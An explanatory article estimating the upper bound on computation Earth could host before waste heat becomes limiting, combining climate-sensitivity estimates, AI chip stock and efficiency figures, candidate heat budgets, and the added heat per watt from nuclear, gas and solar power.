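# How much computation Earth could host before waste heat becomes the limit

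## The quantities involved and their present size

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, and Earth can get rid of extra heat only by growing warmer. These two facts put an upper bound on the amount of computation that people could run on the planet, however cheap chips and electricity become. The bound is a product of three quantities:

*C* = *Q* × *s* × *η*

*C* is the greatest rate of computing that Earth could host, in operations per second. *Q* is the heat budget, the added heat, in watts, that Earth can receive from human activity without exceeding a stated limit on warming or damage. It includes only heat released or absorbed at the surface that would not have been there otherwise. The computing share, *s*, is the fraction of the budget left for computers after subtracting the heat from the rest of the economy. The last factor, *η*, is energy efficiency, the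 number of operations that hardware performs per joule.

Suppose the budget is 100 terawatts (a terawatt, TW, is a trillion watts), computers get half of it, and hardware performs 10¹² operations per joule. Each second, computers then use 5 × 10¹³ joules and perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this is equivalent to 25 billion H100s. All the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 are equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

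The efficiency in that example is close to the rated efficiency of current chips. With a budget in the hundreds of terawatts, present hardware could therefore perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations per second, thousands of times the existing capacity. Of the three factors, only *η* is a matter of engineering; *Q* depends on how much warming people will accept, and *s* on how much energy they want for everything else.

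### From electricity to heat

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is used, and one watt is one joule per second. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, or 2,160 joules, to reply to a 100-word prompt. A data centre with a power of one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) uses a billion joules every second it runs.

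The heat budget is a rate too, because Earth sheds heat continuously. Energy statistics often use terawatt-hours per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady 1 TW equals 8,760 terawatt-hours per year.

Almost all of the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. A chip computes by moving electric charge on and off the tiny capacitances of its transistors and wires, and the resistance along the way turns the electrical energy into heat. The resulting pattern of bits stores a negligible amount of energy. Light that carries data out of the building along optical fibre warms whatever absorbs it, and friction turns the motion of the air from the fans into heat. The minimum heat released by erasing one bit, the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, but present chips run far above it.

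Cooling moves heat from the chips to the surroundings without reducing the total. In a modern data centre, as Ostrovsky describes it, a liquid flows through metal plates against the servers, picks up their heat and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The pumps and chillers add heat of their own. Evaporating water only delays the release of heat, since the vapour gives up the same amount when it condenses. A more efficient cooling system reduces the total only by using less electricity.

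### Earth's energy balance

Each square metre of Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night and over the whole globe. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of it, and the planet absorbs the remaining 240 W/m². Earth's surface measures about 510 trillion square metres, so the planet absorbs roughly 122,000 TW in total.

Space is a vacuum, and the only way for this energy to leave is as infrared radiation. In a steady climate Earth radiates away as much as it absorbs. How much a body radiates depends on its temperature, by the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

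*F* = σ*T*⁴, with σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴

Setting *F* to 240 W/m² gives a temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases absorb infrared from the surface, and much of the radiation that escapes to space comes from higher, colder air.

If human activity released a further 1 W/m², or 510 TW over the whole Earth, the planet would at first receive 241 W/m² and still radiate 240. The surplus heat would accumulate, mostly in the oceans, and raise the temperature. A warmer planet radiates more, so the surplus would shrink until the outflow reached 241 W/m² and the warming stopped. The law above puts the rise at about 0.27 °C. The real figure would be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour and ice retreats, and both changes add to the warming. The limit is gradual because the planet can still shed heat at any load. Each further watt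 adds some warming, so setting a limit means deciding how much warming is too much.

Waste heat warms the planet separately from the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide. It adds energy to the climate only while its source is running, whereas carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space for centuries after it is emitted. A nuclear-powered data centre still warms the planet, even though it emits almost no carbon dioxide.

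### Operations, precision and efficiency

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure the total work done, as joules do, and FLOP/s measures the speed. Recent training runs for the largest language models take around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Ostrovsky. One H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 1,600 years to do that many operations.

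A count of operations means little without their precision, the number of bits the hardware uses to store each number. Eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values, and sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536. Low-precision operations need smaller circuits and move less data, and language models still work well at low precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments by the main manufacturers, rates chips by their 8-bit operations because companies now widely use 8-bit formats to run models and the major laboratories also train with them. The choice of precision usually makes little difference to how chips compare, because halving the number of bits tends to double the rated speed.

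How much faster a newer chip is can depend on the numerical precision used. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems each put 72 chips in a rack, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives their 4-bit ratings as 720 and 1,080 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP), or 10 and 15 petaFLOP/s per chip. In 8-bit operations, Epoch AI rates both chips at about 5 petaFLOP/s. The newer chip is therefore 50% faster at 4 bits but no faster at 8. An estimate for the whole planet can be ambiguous in the same way if it takes chip efficiency at 4 bits but measures useful work at 8 or 16.

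Different types of chips are commonly compared in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, while an H20, the version Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15. Because speeds vary this much, the number of chips is a poor guide to capacity.

A chip's energy efficiency, in FLOP/J, is its speed divided by its power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1,453 watts, including its share of the power used by the server and other computing equipment, which gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. The value depends on which equipment is counted. The chip alone is rated at 700 watts, which would give 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Multiplying those 700 watts by 2.5, to include the networking, power supply and cooling of the whole building, lowers the efficiency to 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J.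 The lowest value is the right one for a heat budget, because the cooling and other equipment also release heat.

All of these are rated speeds. Epoch AI fitted a model of chip performance to 111 benchmark runs of one large language model. It found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated speed when calculation was the bottleneck, and that at other times they were limited by the supply of data from memory. A bound in rated operations is therefore somewhat higher than a bound in usable operations.

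### The present scale

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 TW, counting all fuels and purposes. Averaged over Earth's surface, this is 0.039 W/m².

AI accounts for a very small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for the rest of the data centre. That factor comes from one kind of Nvidia server and agrees with the finding, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that chips draw about 40% of the power in AI data centres. The notes to the sales database give a factor closer to two, which would make the total 24 GW. The 30 GW estimate is also based on every chip being installed and running at full power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a figure of 10 GW,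 which comes from an earlier count and covers only the chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative chip sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running at that date if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. Scaling the 30 GW figure in the same proportion gives 18 to 24 GW, which is probably a better estimate of the real capacity.

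These counts rest mainly on revenue and estimated prices, since most manufacturers do not publish their sales. Nvidia's can be checked against a statement by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million chips of the later Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The larger gap, about 15%, hardly matters to a calculation whose other inputs are uncertain by factors of several.

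The two totals are also consistent with each other. Twenty million H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10²² FLOP/s, and dividing by 30 GW gives 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J for the whole stock, which is between the two values for an H100 with its surroundings. At 4 × 10²² FLOP/s, all the world's AI chips together would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 40 minutes.

The figures for 2026 are less complete, but they all show growth. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second and a tenth of everything sold through 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large data centres as of July, with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the capacity deployed worldwide. These figures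 imply a world total of 44 million, but that estimate is unreliable because the 12 million include sites still under construction. For power, Ostrovsky gives only "tens of gigawatts" in mid-2026, with the power requirements of data centres roughly doubling each year. A doubling over 2026 would bring the 30 GW to about 60 GW by the end of the year.

| Quantity | Total power | Average over Earth's surface |
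|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed | 122,000 TW | 240 W/m² |
| Added heat of 1 W/m², for comparison | 510 TW | 1 W/m² |
| World energy use | 20 TW | 0.039 W/m² |
| AI data centres, end of 2026, if power doubled in the year | 0.06 TW | 0.00012 W/m² |
| AI data centres, end of 2025, at full use | 0.03 TW | 0.00006 W/m² |

AI's heat at the end of 2025 was therefore about 0.006% of 1 W/m², and even if it has doubled since then, it is still only about 0.01%. Under the simple radiation law, which leaves out feedbacks, 30 GW warms the planet by about 16 millionths of a degree. The heat is far more concentrated near data centres. A 1 GW campus on four square kilometres gives off 250 watts per square metre of its land, about as much as the average square metre of Earth absorbs from the sun.

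Computation is still far from a planet-wide heat limit. The present stock of chips needs about 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent, with everything included. At that rate, 510 TW, which is 1 W/m² over the Earth's whole surface, would run about 340 billion H100-equivalents, or 17,000 times the number sold by the end of 2025.

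## Choosing how much added heat to allow

The 1 W/m² limit in the comparison with 340 billion H100s had no stated justification. Setting a heat budget requires using physics to convert watts into degrees of warming, and judging how much warming is acceptable.

### From degrees to watts

The simplest conversion is the radiation law, which gave 0.27 °C for 1 W/m² of added heat. In general, if *F* is the absorbed sunlight and *q* the added heat, both per square metre, the temperature rises from *T*₀ to

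*T* = *T*₀ (1 + *q*/*F*)^(1/4)

For small *q*, the warming is close to *T*₀*q*/(4*F*). Using Earth's surface temperature of 288 K for *T*₀, instead of the 255 K at which the planet radiates to space, raises the result slightly, to 0.30 °C per W/m². Both values are too low because they leave out feedbacks from water vapour and melting ice.

Climate scientists include the feedbacks with a linear rule:

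Δ*N* = Δ*F* + *α*Δ*T*

Δ*F* is the forcing, an imposed change in the planet's energy balance, in W/m². Δ*T* is the warming, and *α*, a negative number, is the change in the balance for each degree of warming. Δ*N* is the surplus still heating the planet. When the climate has settled, Δ*N* is zero and the warming is the forcing times a sensitivity, *λ* = −1/*α*.

The value of *λ* comes from studies of carbon dioxide. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues), a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), estimates that doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 W/m² and eventually warms the surface by 3 °C. Dividing the warming by the added heat gives 0.76, or about 0.8 °C per W/m². The chapter's "very likely" range for the warming, 2 to 5 °C, corresponds to 0.5 to 1.3 °C per W/m². The upper end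 is less certain because the evidence does not rule out warming of more than 5 °C.

One watt per square metre is 510 TW over the whole Earth, so the heat budget *Q* for a tolerated warming Δ*T* is

*Q* = 510 TW × Δ*T*/*λ*

With *λ* at 0.8, each tolerated degree allows about 640 TW. The range of *λ* stretches this from 400 to 1,000 TW.

Applying a sensitivity for carbon dioxide to waste heat assumes that each causes the same warming per watt. Carbon dioxide acts throughout the global atmosphere, while waste heat enters the air near the ground, mostly over industrial regions, so the same number of watts could affect clouds, sea ice and the ocean differently. *Nuclear power to tackle climate change* (Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner, 2019) partly tests this assumption. It uses a climate model with a detailed ocean and a simplified atmosphere, in which heat is released where countries use energy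 and grows by 2% a year. By 2100 the added heat averaged 0.201 W/m² and the world was 0.086 °C warmer, which is 0.43 °C per W/m².

That is well below 0.8, but the ocean had not had time to warm fully. The fair comparison is with the IPCC's transient figure, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for 70 years. The best estimate is 1.8 °C, or 0.46 °C per W/m². The two values are nearly equal, which supports treating waste heat like a greenhouse forcing, at least for the global average and for small loads.

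The sensitivity is still disputed. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues included the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 and again estimated the transient figure at about 1.8 °C. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* finds that the trends since 2001 support a higher value. A higher sensitivity would shrink every budget in proportion.

### Three standard budgets

Three heat budgets cover most of the range people might choose. Each budget includes the heat from all human activity, so computers can use only the part that the rest of the economy doesn't.

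| Heat budget | Average over Earth's surface | Eventual warming | Range | Multiple of present world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 TW | 0.1 W/m² | 0.08 °C | 0.05–0.13 °C | 2.5 |
| 500 TW | 1 W/m² | 0.8 °C | 0.5–1.3 °C | 25 |
| 1,600 TW | 3.1 W/m² | 2.5 °C | 1.6–4.0 °C | 80 |

The largest allowance would add as much forcing as all human influences on the climate exert today. The Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC) project put that total at about 3.10 W/m² in 2025.

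### Where to set the limit

A cautious rule would allow only as much heat as leaves no detectable mark on the global climate. The 50 TW budget roughly meets it. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, find that human-induced warming is rising by 0.27 °C per decade, so the 0.08 °C from 50 TW equals about three years of warming at that rate. It is also much smaller than the uncertainty in their estimate of human-induced warming over the past decade, which is 1.24 °C, give or take roughly a quarter of a degree. Flanner (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, found statistically significant warming of 0.4 to 0.9 °C over whole continents under one projection of waste heat for 2100, but none with the waste heat produced at the time of the study or the amount projected for 2040. The rule's weakness is that whether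 warming can be detected depends on the noise in the climate and the quality of the instruments, and has little to do with harm.

Kümmel (2024), in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, sets what he calls the heat barrier at about 300 TW. He thinks waste heat at that level would probably change the climate even without human-caused greenhouse warming. Under the linear rule, that load would warm Earth by just under half a degree.

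A temperature target seems simpler, and governments already have one, but greenhouse gases have used most of the warming it allows. In the Paris Agreement, governments undertook to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. Human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, which leaves 0.63 °C below 2 °C. At 640 TW per degree, that would allow about 400 TW of added heat, but at the present pace greenhouse warming will use up all of that margin in 23 years.

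Even the 400 TW figure is too high, because the oceans are still warming in response to the present forcing. At a sensitivity of 0.8 °C per W/m², a total forcing of 2.5 W/m² eventually produces 2 °C of warming, and the present forcing is already 3.1 W/m². If it stayed there, a 2 °C limit would allow no waste heat. If greenhouse forcing fell to 1.5 W/m², for example, the limit would allow 1 W/m² of waste heat, or about 500 TW. To have a heat budget of hundreds of terawatts, people would therefore have to eliminate most of the greenhouse forcing first or accept more total warming than they have agreed to.

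The same problem arises with planetary boundaries, a set of nine limits that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009 to mark a safe range for the Earth system. The climate boundary includes a limit of 1 W/m² on total human forcing. Waste heat could reach 500 TW within that limit if it were the only forcing, but total human forcing is already three times the limit. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) proposes a tenth boundary for the heat from AI, offset by whatever AI does to make the economy more efficient or to reduce greenhouse warming. It also warns that accumulating heat will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, even if Earth's energy imbalance stays constant. In their IPCC chapter, Forster and colleagues estimate that this imbalance, the surplus energy the planet absorbs, was 0.79 W/m², or 400 TW, for 2006 to 2018. AI's heat output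 at the end of 2025 was 0.03 TW, less than a ten-thousandth of that. The 6.5-year estimate therefore reflects the effect of greenhouse gases and gives no basis for a limit on computing.

### Waste heat as an economic cost

Economists would weigh the damage from warming against the value of what the energy produces. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, do part of this. They start from a standard growth model, in which output depends on capital, labour and technology, and add a loop: production uses energy, the energy becomes heat, the heat raises the temperature according to the radiation law, and the higher temperature reduces output. The fraction lost is

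*D* = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.0045 Δ*T*²)

One twentieth of the damage slows productivity growth, and the rest reduces output in the same year. A stock of heat-saving technology counteracts the damage by lowering the heat released per unit of output.

The result depends on how fast heat-saving technology improves. In the main case, it improves by 0.4% a year, while productivity would otherwise grow by 1.9%. Output per person is then 0.7% lower in 2100 than it would be without heat damage, 19% lower in 2200 and 67% lower in 2300. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which the technology improves. If the technology improves faster than productivity, the temperature never rises and no output is lost.

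The dates are much too early. In the simulations, waste heat alone warms the world by 1 to 2 °C by 2100, which would take roughly 4 W/m² or more under a radiation law without feedbacks. Actual waste heat is about 0.04 W/m², and it would only triple by 2100 if energy use grew by 1.5% a year, the rate Curtis and Lugauer cite. Steiglechner and colleagues assumed faster growth and still got less than 0.1 °C of warming. Curtis and Lugauer do warn against reading the simulations as forecasts.

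Their damage formula can still estimate the economic loss under the standard budgets. The 500 TW budget, with 0.8 °C of warming, would reduce output by 0.3%, and the 1,600 TW budget, with 2.5 °C, would reduce it by 2.7%. The effect on growth is slower but eventually larger. At 2.5 °C, it lowers productivity by about 0.14% each year, which compounds to 13% over a century.

Greenhouse warming matters here too, because damage rises with the square of the temperature increase. If damage is measured from the preindustrial climate, adding the same 0.8 °C to the existing 1.37 °C reduces output by 1.2%, four times as much as 0.8 °C would alone. A heat budget chosen this way also depends on the computers' economic value. If they added 5% to world output, the gain would exceed the immediate loss from 1,600 TW, though perhaps not the accumulated loss of growth.

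### Loss of habitability

The most permissive limit is the point at which the planet becomes unfit to live on. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko raised the possibility in the 1960s that heat from human energy use could take us there. He wrote in a 1969 paper that, at the current rate of growth, this heat would be comparable with the energy from the sun "in less than two hundred years". The world then used about 6 TW, so his claim implies that energy use was growing by roughly 5% a year. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, put the actual average from 1965 to 2020 at 2.07%. At that rate, it would take nearly five hundred years.

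Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, quote Budyko's warning and work out the general case, mainly to estimate how long a technological civilisation could last on a planet like Earth. They treat the planet as a single point with a fixed greenhouse effect, assume that all energy people use turns into heat, and let energy use grow by 1, 2 or 3% a year from its 1800 level. They then calculate when the temperature crosses two thresholds. One is 6 °C of warming, which ecological simulations suggest could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. The other is 42 °C, where the upper atmosphere becomes so moist that the planet starts to lose its water to space.

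In their formula, warming of 6 °C requires about 20 W/m² of added heat, or 10,000 TW. Energy use reaches that level about 970 years after 1800 at 1% growth, 490 years at 2% and 330 years at 3%. Their main conclusion is therefore that sustained growth of around 1% ends habitable conditions within about a thousand years. This conclusion is not very sensitive to the inputs, because the time depends on the logarithm of the heat. Cutting the heat from each unit of energy tenfold would delay the warming by only 230 years at 1% growth, or 116 at 2%.

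The heat loads are less reliable than the dates. The formula leaves out climate feedbacks and gives 0.30 °C of warming per W/m². Balbi and Lingam compare it with Flanner's simulations for the continental United States and western Europe. The formula gives 0.36 °C there, and the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They call this good agreement, but winds carry much of the heat out of those regions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the global average. With the IPCC's sensitivity, 6 °C of warming takes only 7.5 W/m², or 3,800 TW. The actual load may be even lower, because the IPCC expects feedbacks to strengthen as the planet warms.

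A second calculation in the same paper appears to contain a unit error. Balbi and Lingam start with a planet at the cold edge of its star's habitable zone and calculate how much heat would push it past the hot edge. For a star like the sun, the two edges differ by about 900 W/m² of incoming light, and their equations then give a lifetime of 1,350 years at 1% growth and a maximum power of about 460,000 TW. They report a lifetime of less than 1,000 years and a maximum rating on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by power use, equivalent to 300 to 1,000 TW. Entering the light in multiples of Earth's sunlight instead of in W/m² produces numbers like these. The reported range happens to include the 500 TW budget, but it is not evidence of when Earth would become uninhabitable.

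Detailed climate models give a firmer figure for the upper end. In a runaway greenhouse, evaporation traps heat faster than the planet can shed it, and the oceans eventually boil away. Abbot and Malani cite models in which 10% to a little over 21% more sunlight triggers this runaway. If waste heat acts like sunlight, that is 24 to 50 W/m², or 12,000 to 26,000 TW. Balbi and Lingam's formula, which leaves out feedbacks, gives 170 W/m² for even the milder moist state, so the omission matters a great deal at this end of the scale. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) goes further and sets its limit at a surface temperature of 100 °C.

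| Limit | Average added heat | Heat budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C of total warming, if present forcing persists | none | none |
| No detectable global warming | 0.1 W/m² | 50 TW |
| Kümmel's heat barrier | 0.6 W/m² | 300 TW |
| Planetary boundary, if waste heat had all of it | 1 W/m² | 500 TW |
| 1 °C of warming from waste heat alone | 1.25 W/m² | 640 TW |
| Immediate loss of 1% of output, damage formula of Curtis and Lugauer | 1.9 W/m² | 950 TW |
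| 6 °C of warming, with feedbacks | 7.5 W/m² | 3,800 TW |
| Runaway greenhouse, models cited by Abbot and Malani | 24–50 W/m² | 12,000–26,000 TW |

The choice of limit affects the answer far more than any uncertainty in the physics. The budget grows by a factor of at least 240 between undetectable warming and a runaway greenhouse, while the IPCC's range for the sensitivity changes it by a factor of 2.5. Few people would plan for anything near the bottom of the table, since even 6 °C of warming, far less than would make the planet uninhabitable, would be a catastrophe. The realistic choices run from 50 to 1,600 TW, a factor of 32. Within that range, the choice depends most on whether waste heat has to share a temperature target with greenhouse gases.

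### What a global average hides

All of these budgets apply to the climate after it has settled, which takes centuries. According to the IPCC chapter, the ocean absorbs 91% of the surplus heat, which slows the warming of the surface. After 70 years of steady growth in waste heat, the surface would have warmed by about 60% of what that level of heat would eventually cause. A budget based on the temperature in that year would allow 1,100 TW for one degree of warming, while the long-run budget is 640 TW. A heat load that runs for a few decades and then stops never produces its full warming, so a temporary burst of computing could exceed the long-run budget without exceeding the temperature limit.

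The heat is also very unevenly distributed. Flanner's inventory put waste heat at 0.028 W/m² averaged over the whole Earth, but 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, which presents the same data, notes that these regional values are up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide. In simulations by Steiglechner and colleagues, temperature responded most strongly near the sources and in the Arctic, where melting ice amplifies the response. The simulations also showed signs of change in North Atlantic circulation.

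Effects far from the source may be larger than the average suggests. In a model used by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2014) in *Anthropogenic heat release*, concentrated heat altered atmospheric circulation and warmed the high latitudes of Eurasia and North America by 1 to 2 °C. Flanner's experiments with the heat being released at the time showed no significant warming even at continental scale, so the evidence conflicts.

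The contrast would be sharper for data centres. If the United States hosted a quarter of a 500 TW budget, the heat would average about 15 W/m² over its contiguous states, about 40 times Flanner's figure. Data centres using the full 500 TW would cover two million square kilometres, about the area of Mexico, if they were as dense as a 1 GW campus on four square kilometres. Wind and water would carry much of the heat away, but the land around the computers could become too hot to live on while the global average stayed within its limit. Operators could avoid this by spreading the sites out or putting them at sea, which would not change the global budget.

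## Counting the heat: energy sources and computing's share

A data centre gives off the same heat whatever powers it, but a heat budget includes only heat that would not have reached Earth's surface anyway. The amount of new heat therefore depends on the source of the electricity. A nuclear plant adds about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity it delivers, while a wind farm adds almost none.

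If *h* is the added heat per watt of electricity, the bound becomes

*C* = *Q* × *s* × *η* / *h*

The simpler formula, without *h*, assumes that each watt of electricity adds exactly one watt of heat.

### Fuels, reactors and natural flows

Coal, gas, uranium and the hydrogen for fusion hold energy that would otherwise stay there, so everything they release when people use them is added heat. Much of this energy never becomes electricity. A power plant that runs on heat can convert at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the temperature of the steam or gas and *T*c that of the cooling water, both in kelvin. With steam at 600 K and water at 300 K, the maximum is one half.

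Nuclear plants convert about a third of their heat into electricity. For each watt that reaches a data centre, the plant has already released two more into the river or the air, so *h* is 3. The best gas plants convert about 60%, which gives an *h* of 1.7. A fusion reactor that boiled water would do no better than other steam plants, and only a design that turned the motion of its charged particles directly into electricity could approach an *h* of 1. Within a heat budget of 500 TW, ordinary nuclear plants could supply only about 170 TW of electricity.

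Friction would have turned the motion of wind, rivers and tides into heat anyway, so Balbi and Lingam count these sources as adding little or no heat directly, though they may affect the climate in other ways. They consider it an open question whether these sources could supply a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing. Sunlight that satellites collect and beam to the ground would otherwise have missed Earth, so all of it counts as added heat.

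### Solar panels

A solar panel on the ground uses light that was already arriving, so it adds heat only to the extent that it absorbs more sunlight than the surface it covers would.

A solar panel in a desert that receives 250 W/m² of sunlight, averaged over day and night, might reflect 5% of the light and convert 20% into electricity. It absorbs 237.5 W/m², of which 50 leaves as electricity and 187.5 heats the panel and the air around it. The electricity turns into heat in a data centre elsewhere, so the full 237.5 W/m² ends up heating the planet. Without the panel, bright sand with a reflectivity of 0.35 would have absorbed 162.5 W/m². The panel therefore adds 75 W/m² of heat for 50 W/m² of electricity, so *h* is 1.5.

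Dark ground with a reflectivity of 0.10 would have absorbed 225 W/m² without the panel. The panel adds only 12.5 W/m² for the same 50 W/m² of electricity, so *h* is 0.25. The site receives less heat, 187.5 W/m² instead of 225, because 50 W/m² leaves as electricity. In the climate simulations in *Impact of solar panels on global climate* (2016), the panels likewise cooled the regions where they stood, and the electricity warmed the cities that used it, which offset the cooling.

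In general,

*h* = *k* (*a*g − *a*p) / *ε*

where *a*g and *a*p are the reflectivities of the ground and the panel, and *ε* is the panel's efficiency. The remaining factor, *k*, corrects for the air. Some of the light that bright sand reflects never gets back to space, because the air absorbs it or scatters it down again. The planet would have kept that part even without the panel, so it isn't added heat.

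Bright and O'Halloran (2019), in *Developing a monthly radiative kernel for surface albedo change from satellite climatologies*, tested six simple ways to make this correction against four climate models. One of the older rules sets *k* at 0.85, the average share of reflected light that escapes through a clear sky. The rule that matched the models best came from a computer search through more than 100 billion formulas. It sets *k* to the square root of the fraction of sunlight that reaches the ground, which gives about 0.84 where 70% gets through and 0.71 where clouds reduce that to 50%. With *k* at 0.85, *h* falls from 1.5 to 1.3 over bright desert and from 0.25 to 0.21 over dark ground.

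A common mistake is to add the electricity to the extra absorption as if it were separate heat. In the desert example, this would give 125 W/m², but the 50 W/m² of electricity is already part of what the panel absorbed. The opposite mistake, also common, is to count solar power as adding no heat.

Balbi and Lingam's own formula for solar power avoids both, but it treats all the light a panel absorbs as useful power. Taking the planet's reflectivity as 0.3, they conclude that the heating is at least 30% of the power. A 20% efficient panel converts only a fifth of the light it absorbs into electricity, which raises the ratio fivefold to 1.5. The reflectivity of 0.3 is also too high for most ground, because it includes light that clouds reflect before it can reach a panel. Donohoe and Battisti (2010), in *Atmospheric and surface contributions to planetary albedo*, attribute 88% of the planet's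 reflectivity to the atmosphere.

### Real solar fields

Actual solar farms perform worse than the example. Stern, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies*, studied a solar field in the Arava valley in southern Israel. The desert there receives 245 W/m² of sunlight and reflects 38% of it, while the field reflects 17%, so the field absorbs an extra 51 W/m². It delivers 123 kilowatt-hours per square metre each year, an average of only 14 W/m². Before the correction for the air, that is 3.7 watts of added heat for each watt of electricity, more than a nuclear plant adds.

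Old panels are part of the reason. They convert about 12% of the light, and 20% panels would lower the ratio to 2.2. The layout matters too, since panels cover 43% of the site and their shadows darken some of the soil between them without producing power. The operator's height restrictions prevented a direct measurement of reflectivity, so Stern and colleagues estimated the 0.17 from drone photographs and the reflectivity of each part. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, cites 0.23 for a different farm on open desert sand. That value would lower the Arava ratio to 2.6.

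Fields in less reflective regions add much less heat. Stern and colleagues report that fields in Germany and Panama, where the ground reflects about 20% of sunlight, add 0.7 and 0.9 watts of heat per watt, respectively, before the correction.

| Source | Added heat per watt of electricity, *h* |
|---|---|
| Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power | near 0 |
| Solar, dark ground, 20% panels | 0.2 |
| Solar field in Germany | 0.6 |
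| Solar field in Panama | 0.8 |
| Fusion with direct conversion, at best | 1 |
| Solar, bright desert, 20% panels | 1.3 |
| Efficient gas plant | 1.7 |
| Nuclear plant with steam turbines | 3 |
| Solar field in the Arava desert, 12% panels | 3.1 |

The solar values in the table all use *k* = 0.85. A working value of 1 is reasonable for a mixed supply, though it is somewhat too high for good solar sites and too low for steam power plants.

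A climate model provides a check on the desert figure. Lu and Smith's *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy* describes simulations in which panels covering 20% or 50% of the Sahara warm the world by 0.16 °C or 0.39 °C. In the corrected desert example, panels absorb an extra 64 W/m², so covering a fifth of the Sahara's roughly 9 million square kilometres would add 115 TW. The linear rule of 640 TW per degree then gives 0.18 °C of warming, or 0.45 °C if panels cover half the desert. The match is closer than one would expect from such a crude estimate, since the model also includes changes in vegetation, rainfall and sea ice.

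The regional effects were much larger. Lu and Smith report that the tropical rain belt shifted north and the Amazon lost roughly as much rain as the Sahara gained. A solar build-out could do serious damage while using only a quarter of a 500 TW budget.

Darkening the ground with solar panels is a minor drawback as long as solar power replaces fossil fuels. *Net radiative forcing from widespread deployment of photovoltaics* (2009) calculated that the avoided greenhouse warming outweighs the warming from the panels. Stern and colleagues calculate that their desert field makes up for its darkening in about two and a half years. But if the electricity runs additional computers that would not otherwise have been powered by burning fuel, no emissions are avoided to offset the panels' heat.

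### When land runs out before the heat budget

At 50 W/m² of electricity, solar panels would have to cover 10 million square kilometres, about the area of Canada, to supply 500 TW. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* puts the solar industry's present output at 240 GW, so 500 TW is roughly 2,000 times as much. Supplying 2,000 TW would require 40 million square kilometres of panels, more than a quarter of all land.

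| | 500 TW of electricity | 2,000 TW of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Panels without gaps, 50 W/m² | 10 million km² (7% of land) | 40 million km² (27%) |
| Fields like the one in the Arava, 14 W/m² | 36 million km² (24%) | 142 million km² (96%) |
| Added heat over dark ground | 106 TW | 425 TW |
| Added heat over bright desert | 640 TW | 2,550 TW |

The heat rows assume panels that are 20% efficient, with no gaps between them. Over bright desert, heat is the tighter limit. Generating about 390 TW of electricity would use up a 500 TW heat budget and take 8 million square kilometres of panels, which would fit inside the Sahara.

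Over dark ground, the same budget would allow about 2,400 TW, but the panels would cover 47 million square kilometres, about as much land as all farming uses today, including pasture. Most dark ground is already farmland or forest. With the 1,600 TW budget, the panels would cover every continent before they reached the heat limit. Panels therefore use up the heat budget fastest on the land that is easiest to spare. Floating panels could avoid this problem, because water is nearly as dark as they are.

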